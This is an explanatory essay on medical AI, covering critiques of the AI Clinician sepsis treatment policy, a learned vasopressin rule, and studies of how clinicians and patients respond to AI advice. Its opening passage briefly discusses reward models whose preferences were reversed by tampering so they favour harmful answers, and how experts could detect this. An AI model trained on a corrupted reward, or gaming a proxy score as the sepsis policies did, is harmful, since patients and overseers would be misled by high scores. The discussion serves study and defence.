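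Real experts don't choose the harmful answer in every pair, so this experiment doesn't show that ordinary mistakes would have the same effect. Puri and Prakash also measured the reward models' choices, not the behaviour of language models trained on their scores. The more immediate risk is tampering, because developers often download reward models that someone else has trained. They could detect a reversal this large with a few dozen expert-labelled pairs from several fields, since the original Llama version chose the sound answer in all 799 pairs.

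## When a treatment policy departs from doctors' practice, who is right?

Experts can expose a corrupted reward model with a few dozen test pairs because they know which answers are harmful. They have no comparable standard for judging doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Both treatments can restore blood pressure, but excess fluid collects in the tissues, and vasopressors can cut off blood to the fingers or the gut. Doctors' doses vary widely, and trials have not established the best balance. If a learned policy recommends different doses, the doctors may be wrong, but letting an untested policy treat patients to find out would be dangerous.

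### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained the AI Clinician on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, described each step with 48 variables such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and used a clustering program to group the steps into 750 states. The system's 25 actions combined five levels of each of the two treatments.

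The researchers then counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, and used these counts to simulate an intensive care unit. The system received 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died, with no other rewards. The discount factor γ was 0.99, so a death late in the stay counted nearly as much as an early one. The researchers started with a random policy, estimated the value of every action under it, switched each state to its best action, and repeated the last two steps until the policy stopped changing.

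The team built 500 such policies from different groupings of the patients, kept the one with the highest value by a cautious estimate, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Doctors had given vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy recommended them 30% of the time. When the doctors' vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in 75% of cases.

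Komorowski and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that the policy was better than the doctors' practice. Its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. They concluded that the system's treatments had a reliably higher value on average than the doctors' and could improve outcomes, but that the system needed prospective trials. In the university's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton described a system that predicted the best treatment strategy.

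The estimated value of 84.5 implies that better doses of two existing treatments would have prevented at least half the deaths. Without discounting, that value would mean that about 8% of patients died, because 92 survivors and 8 deaths in every hundred average 84 points. Discounting shrinks the rewards, so the implied death rate is even lower. The actual rate in those hospitals was 16.4%. Such a large reduction would be remarkable because, as the researchers themselves noted, attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed for more than a decade.

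### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

The estimate of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which uses records of other people's decisions to estimate how a policy would have done. The most common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. The weight of a patient's record is

w = ∏ πₑ(aₜ | sₜ)/π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where sₜ is the patient's state at step t and aₜ is the treatment the doctors gave. The numerator is the probability that the new policy would choose that treatment, and the denominator is the probability that doctors would. The symbol ∏ means that the ratios for all the steps are multiplied together. The policy's estimated value is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is a patient's total reward. A common variant, which the AI Clinician's developers used, divides by the sum of the weights instead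 of the number of patients. This makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

Suppose ten patients are very sick. Doctors treat nine, of whom three survive, and the untreated patient also survives. Under a policy of never treating anyone, each treated patient has a weight of 0/0.9 = 0, because the policy would not have treated them, and the untreated patient has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Counting survival as 1 and death as 0, the policy's estimated survival rate is (10 × 1)/10, or 100%, because the estimate depends only on the untreated patient, who survived. The doctors' actual rate was 40%, and the same method gives 33% for a policy of always treating.

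If that patient had died, the estimate would have been 0%. More records would make the estimate depend less on luck, but they would not explain why doctors left some patients untreated. The doctors may have seen signs of recovery that the records don't contain. If so, a thousand untreated patients could make "never treat" look just as good, and the estimate would seem far more precise.

Long stays make the problem worse because every step multiplies the weight. If doctors choose the policy's preferred action half the time, only one patient in 8,192 will match it for 13 steps in a row, and that patient will have a weight of 8,192. Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for the evaluation to take its preferred action 99% of the time and some other action 1%. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but a patient whose doctors departed from the policy several times still has almost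 no weight.

### Policies that undertreat the sickest

Three of the AI Clinician's developers already knew about these dangers. They had worked on *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which came out a few months earlier and used similar sepsis records from the same Boston hospital.

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so the records link aggressive treatment with death. The records contain few or no equally sick patients who went untreated, so the learning program rates this rarely tried option as potentially better than one with known bad results. Doctors avoid the option for good reason, but the program has no way to take that reason into account.

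The evaluation did not reliably detect this. One version of importance sampling gave "never treat" a higher score than every other policy, including the doctors', because it counted only patients healthy enough to need neither drug nor fluid. In a test set of 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had any weight in the learned policy's score. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout their stays.

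The researchers also examined the argument that patients do best when their doses match the policy's. They plotted mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended doses, and got the expected U shape, with the fewest deaths where the doses agreed. But a policy that chose doses at random gave a similar curve, and so did one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that usually recommends small doses will appear to match the doses of patients who live. The second kind of evidence therefore provides little support for the AI Clinician.

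Patient records may not support one policy over all others. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Doctors who disagree with one of these policies may well agree with another that the data support equally well.

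### The critique and the reply

In February 2019 a team at Emory University published a longer critique of the AI Clinician, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019). The team pointed out that in most of the original study's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors, and asked how leaving patients with sepsis alone could be better on average. The developers replied the next month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019).

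In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept that the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, since the method ignores anyone who received a drug. They argue that this doesn't discredit the AI Clinician's own score, because a policy biased towards healthy patients would mostly recommend no treatment, and theirs recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This rules out a general bias towards no treatment, but the average dose can rise while the sickest patients get less. The policy would have given vasopressors to many more patients, mostly at low doses, so it could still have undertreated the few who needed high ones. The reply doesn't show what the policy recommended for the sickest patients or how many of them carried any weight in its score, and both are needed to settle the point.

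Jeter and colleagues also argued that hard cases drop out of the comparison. A patient who dies despite excellent care counts against the doctors, but hardly counts against a policy that would have done something else. Komorowski and colleagues responded that little can be learned wherever the policy and the doctors disagree, whichever was right, and that nothing indicates a bias towards the least sick. The first point is true, but it is a reason to distrust the policy's score. Jeter and colleagues were wrong, however, to suggest that importance sampling had taught the system to avoid treating the sickest patients, because the developers used it only to choose among finished policies and to evaluate them. If the system did learn to undertreat, a more likely cause is the scarcity of untreated patients in the records.

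The critics found their most vivid evidence when they reproduced the system themselves. One patient's average blood pressure stayed below the recommended 65 millimetres of mercury for much of a 15-hour period, but their version of the system recommended no treatment. It still scored about 40, while the doctors scored 15 to 20.

This case is weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself. Jeter and colleagues did not yet have the original code, and they used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues fairly object that this was a different model tested on a different group, and that one patient proves little. They add that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours without raising the vasopressor dose much, which suggests they had a reason that the data didn't record. The case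 does still show that a policy built and scored in much the same way can get a high score while giving advice that looks dangerous, so a high score alone doesn't guarantee safety.

As their main safeguard, the developers let the system choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and discarded transitions seen fewer than five times. Doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. The safeguard excludes the most outlandish advice, but 5% is a low threshold when there are 25 actions, because doctors choosing at random would pick each one 4% of the time.

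Five observations are also very few. If a treatment leads to survival 60% of the time, there is about an 8% chance that all five patients who receive it will survive. The system had 18,750 combinations of state and action to learn, and the training data averaged only about ten four-hour steps for each. A program that picks the best-looking action in every state will often pick one that looks best by luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

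The developers, Komorowski and colleagues, have the better argument about whether to reward short-term readings. Jeter and colleagues wanted the system to earn rewards for keeping blood pressure up, as doctors try to do. Komorowski and colleagues reply that blood pressure is only a proxy for survival, which is the real goal. They cite trials in which different blood pressure targets made no difference to mortality, and others in which treatments improved urine output or oxygen levels but worsened survival. The drawback of rewarding only survival is that one reward at the end of a stay gives little indication of which of a dozen or more decisions helped.

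The critics were right about the four-hour steps, which the developers concede are coarse. Vasopressors act almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can drop sharply and a doctor can restore it with the drug within one step. The averaged record may then show a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor, and a system could learn that patients with normal blood pressure need the drug.

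The reply also reports that the simulated hospital predicted a death rate of 22.47% when simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, close to the actual rate of 22.5%. This shows that the simulation reproduces what happened under ordinary care, but it provides little evidence about the treatments that doctors seldom gave, on which the policy's advantage depends.

The critics, like Gottesman and colleagues, gave good reasons to set aside the claim that the AI Clinician would do better than doctors, but they did not show that it would harm patients. By then the developers had narrowed their position. They described the system as a proof of concept, nowhere near ready for clinical use, and accepted that it might have learned some wrong decisions.

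### A learned rule for vasopressin

Researchers have continued to learn sepsis policies from patient records. In *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, Choi, Oh and colleagues trained one on 16,744 admissions. The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025), addresses a narrower question than the AI Clinician did. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays dangerously low, normally receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors may then add vasopressin as a second drug, but guidelines don't say exactly when.

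The system's only decision, made each hour, was whether to start vasopressin. It learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, and the researchers compared its advice with doctors' decisions for 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The table gives medians at the time the drug was started.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
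| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule. About 41% of these patients died. Reducing the odds by 19% from that level would lower the death rate to about 36%.

This design addresses some criticisms of the AI Clinician. The steps are shorter, there are two actions instead of 25, and the result held in three separate sets of hospitals. The researchers also checked for false positives, including by testing an outcome that vasopressin could not plausibly affect. But the evidence still comes from patients whose doctors happened to agree with the rule, and the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S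 of AI*, note that an unrecorded factor with a fairly modest link to both vasopressin use and death (about 46% each) could explain the whole result.

The direction of any such bias is hard to guess. Doctors tend to give vasopressin to sicker patients, which would make a rule that recommends it look worse than it is. Teams that start vasopressin early may also give antibiotics promptly, which would make the rule look better than it is.

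OVISS also included in its reward the short-term readings that the AI Clinician's developers had rejected. The system lost 20 points for a death but gained 1 whenever the norepinephrine dose fell, with further rewards for improvements in blood pressure and other measures. Ignoring discounting, if a patient's dose fell in 20 different hours and the patient then died, the points for the lower doses would cancel the penalty for the death. Murray and colleagues point out that small rewards can accumulate in this way and outweigh the penalty for death. The OVISS researchers repeated the analysis with equal weights for every part of the reward, but that made death count for even less.

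Murray and colleagues also criticise the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison. One of them delayed vasopressin until the norepinephrine dose reached 0.7, although guidelines mention 0.25 to 0.5. A rule of starting at 0.25 would have been a much better test of whether the learned system had discovered anything that a simple rule could not express. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

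### Trials of earlier treatment

Meanwhile, a randomised trial was testing the general direction of the learned rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, VASSPR, which ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital alternated monthly between adding vasopressin when other vasopressors reached a dose equivalent to 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until that dose reached 0.4. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

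Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reported in October 2026 that researchers at Intermountain Health, which runs those hospitals, had found no survival benefit from giving a drug for septic shock earlier. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, published in *JAMA*, and reports that no other outcome improved either.

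This seriously weakens the case that doctors generally start vasopressin too late. The gap between the trial's two thresholds was larger than the gap between the typical doses at which the learned rule and the doctors had started the drug. But the trial did not test the rule itself, which varied the timing between patients. Half of the rule's starting doses fell outside the range of 0.08 to 0.45. VASSPR could also have missed a modest benefit. Its planners designed it to detect a fall of 5.4 percentage points from an expected death rate of 33% with later treatment. If earlier treatment lowered the odds of death by 19%, as OVISS suggests, the fall would be about 4.5 points.

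A small study from one hospital's intensive care unit shows how easily records can appear to support whichever rule a researcher examines. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, examined a local protocol of starting vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 and not before. Among 155 patients, 31% died when doctors had followed the protocol and 53% when they had not, and a large difference remained after adjustment. Yet patients also did better when their care matched the OVISS rule, even though the protocol forbids more than half of the starts that OVISS recommended. As de Nadal acknowledges, such a comparison cannot establish cause. Care may match a rule most often in the patients who are easiest to treat, as with insulin doses after heart surgery.

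Trials have also tested the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressor. A small trial cited in the developers' 2019 reply had found signs that restricting fluid helped. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that later trials in emergency departments and intensive care found no reduction in deaths. The ARISE FLUIDS trial, summarised by St Emlyn's in *To squeeze or not to squeeze. The ARISE-FLUIDS trial*, randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to early vasopressors with restricted fluid or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Clinicians commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, apparently about this trial, describe nearly identical outcomes and no difference in deaths at 90 days.

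These results make it unlikely that doctors could save many lives by shifting everyone towards the AI Clinician's average doses, but they don't rule out a benefit from choosing better doses for each patient. If extra fluid helps half of patients and harms the other half equally, a trial that gives more fluid to everyone will show no effect, but a policy that distinguishes the two groups would save lives. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trial, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, in which doctors used bedside tests to give fluid only to patients whose bodies responded to it, and patients needed organ support for less time. The trial did not use a learned policy, and most of the evidence for learned fluid strategies was still retrospective in 2026.

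### What could settle the dispute

A randomised trial of the policy would be the most convincing test, but a simple trial would need roughly 17,000 patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 31%. VASSPR suggests a way to make this affordable. It built the treatment strategies into the hospitals' ordering software and took most of its data from routine records. Doctors in such a trial must remain free to overrule the system, so the result would apply to the policy as doctors used it. If they overruled it most of the time, a finding of no benefit would be weak evidence against the doses it recommended.

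Before a trial, a hospital can run a policy in shadow mode, where it makes recommendations for current patients that the staff treating them don't see. This tests whether the system works with the information available at the time. The AI Clinician's training data recorded laboratory results at the moment of sampling, so the system sometimes had results that a doctor would still have been waiting for. Shadow mode also shows how often the policy would withhold treatment from patients in shock. It can't show whether the policy's doses are better, because the patients still receive the doctors' treatment, and any comparison of outcomes has the same problems as one based on the old records.

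Clinicians can review the cases in which the policy and the treating doctor differ most, ideally without knowing which recommendation came from the policy or whether the patient lived. For the patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours, neither side in the dispute could tell from a graph whether the doctors had a reason to tolerate it, but reviewers with the full notes could have checked. Such a review works well for finding missing information and plainly dangerous advice. It is much less useful for deciding between two reasonable doses, because the reviewers' opinions rest on the same uncertain evidence as the treating doctors' decisions. The reviewers might therefore reject a policy that was unusual but right.

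Shadow running and case review can also make the eventual trial smaller by identifying the patients whom the policy and the doctors would treat differently. Patients who would get the same treatment either way provide no evidence about which is better. If they make up half of a trial, they halve the average difference between the groups, and the trial needs about four times as many patients to detect it.

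## What does disagreement do to trust?

The effect of a learned sepsis policy on patients would depend on how doctors responded when its advice differed from their own plans. They might ignore a policy they said they trusted, or follow one they doubted. Researchers therefore measure reported trust, which is how much people say they trust a system, separately from reliance, which is how far their decisions follow its advice. Reliance is well placed when people follow good advice and reject bad advice. A nurse who follows every recommendation from a system that is right 80% of the time relies on it wrongly in a fifth of cases.

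### Weight of advice

When a decision is a number, such as a dose, researchers can measure reliance by comparing a person's answers before and after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial)/(advice − initial).

Suppose a doctor plans to give 10 units of a drug, a system recommends 20, and the doctor settles on 14. The weight of advice is (14 − 10)/(20 − 10) = 0.4, so the doctor moved 40% of the way towards the recommendation. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely.

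The formula doesn't work when the advice matches the original plan, because the denominator is then zero. Averages can also be ambiguous, since an average weight of 0.4 could mean that every doctor moved 40% of the way, or that 40% of doctors adopted the advice and the rest ignored it. The weight also doesn't show whether the doctor was right to move. If the best dose was 12 units, the doctor in the example started 2 units too low and ended 2 units too high.

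### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, while a researcher played the nurse. The doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, but told the doctors that they came from an AI system that had done well on past records but had not yet been tested prospectively.

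Each doctor received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe, which gave 228 trials in all. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The paper's abstract gives only a higher figure for the unsafe recommendations, 92%, which includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior colleague would have stopped the treatment. The doctors changed their own doses in 46% of trials.

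The unsafe doses were extreme. One recommendation was to greatly increase the vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice, since a moderately wrong dose would be harder to recognise.

Doctors who stopped a safe recommendation were not necessarily wrong, because a safe dose was not always the best one, and the doctors' own first choices for the same patient varied widely. But frequent stops could make a good system much less useful. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations from a real system were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe recommendations and 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97% of the recommendations they stopped would therefore be safe.

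The doctors did not give significantly less weight to unsafe advice than to safe advice. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Equal weights can produce such different changes because the unsafe advice was further from the doses the doctors had planned. With a weight of 0.2, for instance, advice 0.05 above the planned dose raises that dose by 0.01, and advice 0.40 above raises it by 0.08. These averages don't show whether many doctors moved a little towards the unsafe doses or a few moved a lot.

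Doctors who were more influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for help. Requests for a senior opinion rose from 40% before the doctors saw any advice to 57% after they saw an unsafe recommendation. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so their safety record depended partly on having someone to ask. In one of each doctor's unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's decision about whether to stop the treatment. Two junior doctors who had intended to stop it changed their minds.

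Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but did not clearly pay more attention to the explanations. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were were also unrelated to how much they had looked at them. A sample of 19 could easily miss a modest difference, but the results suggest that the doctors recognised the extreme doses from their own knowledge, without much help from the explanations.

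### Accepting part of the advice

Sivaraman and colleagues gave 24 clinicians real advice from their rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. They chose four patients for whom its advice differed from what most clinicians had done in similar situations. Each participant treated one patient without advice and three with it, while thinking aloud. The researchers identified four patterns of behaviour.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Response to the advice |
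|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Often accepted some parts and rejected, changed or postponed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Seniority did not explain these differences. Both clinicians who always accepted something were attending physicians, the most senior group in the study.

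Clinicians chose the same overall treatment as the AI Clinician 33% of the time without seeing its advice and 42% of the time when they saw it. Their agreement with the treatment that most attending physicians had chosen without advice fell from 63% to 50%. However, only six of the 36 advised decisions that differed from the attending physicians' choice fully matched the system's. For two of the four patients, the system and the attending physicians had favoured the same treatment, so a decision that differed from the physicians' choice could not match the system's. The study was also too small to rule out chance. Still, it suggests that advice can move clinicians away from usual practice without leading them to adopt the system's full recommendation.

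Such a compromise may be an untested treatment. The AI Clinician estimates the value of a combination of fluid and vasopressor, assuming that later treatment also follows its policy. A doctor who accepts only the vasopressor dose gives a different combination, which may be worse than either original plan. The table gives invented values for a patient who needs either extra fluid or a higher vasopressor dose, but not both.

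| | Low vasopressor | High vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| **Little fluid** | 40 | 80 |
| **More fluid** | 75 | 55 |

Suppose the system recommends little fluid and a high vasopressor dose, with a value of 80, while the doctor plans more fluid and a low vasopressor dose, with a value of 75. If the doctor keeps the fluid but accepts the higher vasopressor dose, the value falls to 55. Changing the timing can have a similar effect. One clinician in the study agreed that the patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait up to a couple of hours. The system's estimate for giving both at once does not apply to that plan.

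A compromise may also be better than the system's advice, since a doctor can adjust the advice to account for information the system lacks. Sivaraman and colleagues thought that negotiation came closest to appropriate reliance when a decision had no clear right answer. But negotiation would make a trial of the system harder to interpret, and several clinicians wanted credible evidence of better outcomes before they would trust the advice.

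Advice can also influence doctors who don't accept it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 doctors training in intensive care worked through four complex sepsis cases with several kinds of AI display. They were more confident when a display supported their plan, and they rarely accepted a plan that conflicted with their own assessment. But for one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. Nine of the 12 then gave them. One doctor disagreed with advice to withhold vasopressors and, while explaining why, thought of a kidney complication of liver disease that might be making the patient worse. A count would record this as a rejected recommendation, although it helped the doctor think about the case.

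### Less trust in wrong advice, but frequent acceptance

The doctors in the London simulation rejected most of the bad advice, but that advice was unusually easy to recognise. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with less obvious errors. In it, 59 nurses and nine physicians each saw 21 recommendations, 11 of which were deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each one, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it had been correct.

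Participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than correct ones on a scale from 1 to 7, after adjustment for other factors. But they accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (112 of 680). The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those answers, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the correct ones.

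These figures mean that participants made the right choice about 66% of the time. They would have been right 52% of the time if they had rejected every recommendation, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But they kept accepting many wrong recommendations even though feedback repeatedly showed that the system was unreliable.

The results don't show that people knowingly accepted advice they distrusted. People may have trusted and accepted some convincing but wrong recommendations, while more obvious errors lowered the average trust rating. A hospital that relied on average ratings could still be misled, because people did not usually reject wrong advice even though they trusted it less on average.

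The study's findings probably apply more to how people judge unfamiliar advice than to how doctors make diagnoses. Most participants were nurses, the cases were short written descriptions, and the researchers recruited through an online panel without checking professional credentials. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their findings with a study of 223 dermatologists, who generally relied little on AI advice but more when it was correct. Too little reliance can also be a problem, as in the NOHARM trial, where physicians often left GPT-5.4's appropriate suggestions out of their plans.

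### Who defers to AI

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how people with different levels of medical knowledge responded to AI diagnoses. They asked 623 members of the public to decide whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without an AI system that was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

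AI advice raised the public's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mainly because people followed a system that was usually right. Written explanations produced both the largest gain in accuracy, 13.4 percentage points when the system was right, and the largest loss, 21.1 points when it was wrong. With no explanation, the gain was 8.6 points and the loss was 14.6.

Because the system was right on 10 of every 12 photographs, advice with a written explanation produced a net gain of about (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12 = 7.7 points. If people responded the same way to a less accurate system, its advice would stop helping at an accuracy of about 61%.

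The explanations could mislead even when they contained no invented details. In one case, the system mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. The language model's explanation cited the mole's irregular shape, border and colour, which are warning signs of melanoma but can also occur in harmless moles. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who deferred most to AI were also the least accurate without it, so they stood to gain the most from its advice but were also the least able to tell when it was wrong.

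A second experiment gave 153 primary-care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in each photograph. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice did not lower their accuracy, even with a persuasive explanation. Physicians gained most when they saw the system's answer without an explanation.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but a group that starts at 11.5% has little accuracy to lose. The physicians' task also differed from the public's. A group of 320 medical students is a better comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the students deferred noticeably more to incorrect advice than the physicians did, which supports the view that clinical experience helps.

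Both the public and the physicians also did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Orson Xu, the lead researcher, suggests in Zewe's article that clinicians usually compare an explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts may use it to form an opinion. Showing the advice first may make a physician behave more like a non-expert.

### When patients see both opinions

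Patients may now learn that an AI system disagrees with their doctor. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 American adults in 2024 to imagine getting the results of a lung cancer scan. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four reports, and asked how much they agreed with the radiologist and which test they would choose next.

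| Report | Agreement with radiologist (1 to 6) | Would follow radiologist | Would choose immediate testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone advises a repeat scan in six months | 4.57 | 63% | 37% |
| Radiologist and AI both advise a repeat scan | 4.55 | 63% | 37% |
| Radiologist advises a repeat scan, AI advises immediate testing | 4.01 | 48% | 52% |
| Radiologist advises immediate testing, AI advises a repeat scan | 4.63 | 64% | 64% |

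Disagreement reduced confidence in the radiologist only when the AI system recommended more testing. The radiologist gave the same advice in the first three rows, so the AI system's different opinion caused the 15-point drop in the share of participants who would follow that advice. Participants also rated the radiologist lower as a provider in this case.

When the radiologist and the AI system disagreed, most participants chose immediate testing whichever one recommended it, and more did so when it was the radiologist. The results therefore don't show that people trusted the AI system more than the radiologist. Many may have preferred an unnecessary test to the risk of missing a cancer. In line with this, people who generally wanted more medical care reacted more negatively when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI system did. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm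 could therefore lose a patient's confidence, although real patients could ask questions that these participants could not.

Agreement with AI did not increase confidence in the radiologist in this experiment. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, surveyed 546 people in China who had used AI to interpret their own symptoms. In this group, people who said that AI and their doctors had tended to agree did report more trust in doctors. So did those who said that AI had helped them understand their doctors' reasoning.

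Interviews with another 48 people suggest how agreement might strengthen trust. One person with stomach pain feared a viral infection, but AI and a doctor both identified recent meals as the more likely cause. The patient became more willing to accept the doctor's diagnosis and reported trusting the doctor more.

The survey can't show that agreement caused the higher trust. People who think well of both AI and doctors may remember them as agreeing more often. The researchers did not adjust for other differences between respondents, and the AI consultation and the doctor's visit could have been about different illnesses. The American experiment is better evidence about cause and effect, but it used one imaginary scan result that gave participants little reason to doubt the radiologist. Agreement may matter more to a patient who arrives with a different diagnosis in mind.

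Disagreement can also damage trust later. Another patient in Ding and Wang's study had radiating pain, which AI suggested might be shingles. A doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. After the examination found nothing wrong and a second doctor said shingles could cause such pain, the patient trusted the first doctor less. This reaction is understandable but may be unfair, since checking for a more dangerous cause can be the right decision even when the result is normal.

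### What a disagreement should change

If a question has one right answer, a disagreement proves that at least one side is wrong. How much trust each side should lose depends on how often it has been right before. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no diagnostic question correctly 90% of the time, a system does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right about 69% of the time and the system about 31%.

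| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 72% | 18% |
| **Doctor wrong** | 8% | 2% |

The doctor and the system disagree in 26% of cases, and the doctor is right in 69% of those (18/26). When they agree, they are right in 97% of cases (72/74). A disagreement should make the doctor less confident, but the doctor's answer is still more likely to be right. If the system were right 95% of the time, the doctor would be right in only 32% of disagreements and should usually defer to the system.

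A disagreement can reasonably reduce trust in a system before anyone knows who was right. Suppose a doctor who is right 90% of the time thinks a system is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 60% of the time). The doctor would disagree with a good system in 18% of cases and with a poor one in 42%. After one disagreement, the probability that the system is good falls from 50% to 18/(18 + 42), or 30%.

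This reasoning depends on the doctor's estimate of their own accuracy. A doctor who greatly overestimates it will blame the system for disagreements caused by their own errors. Several clinicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study judged the AI Clinician by whether it matched their usual practice or the guidelines, and one said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." This comparison is a sensible way to detect absurd advice, but it would also lead clinicians to distrust a system that had found a better treatment.

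Trust based on agreement has the opposite weakness. If a system always copies the doctor, their agreement gives no new information, and the doctor's answer is still right 90% of the time rather than 97%. A system that learned from doctors' past decisions may share many of their mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. One clinician in Sivaraman and colleagues' study imagined a system that matched the clinician's own decisions 95% of the time and could run overnight without waking anyone. It could save a lot of work, but it could improve on the clinician's decisions only in the other 5% of cases.

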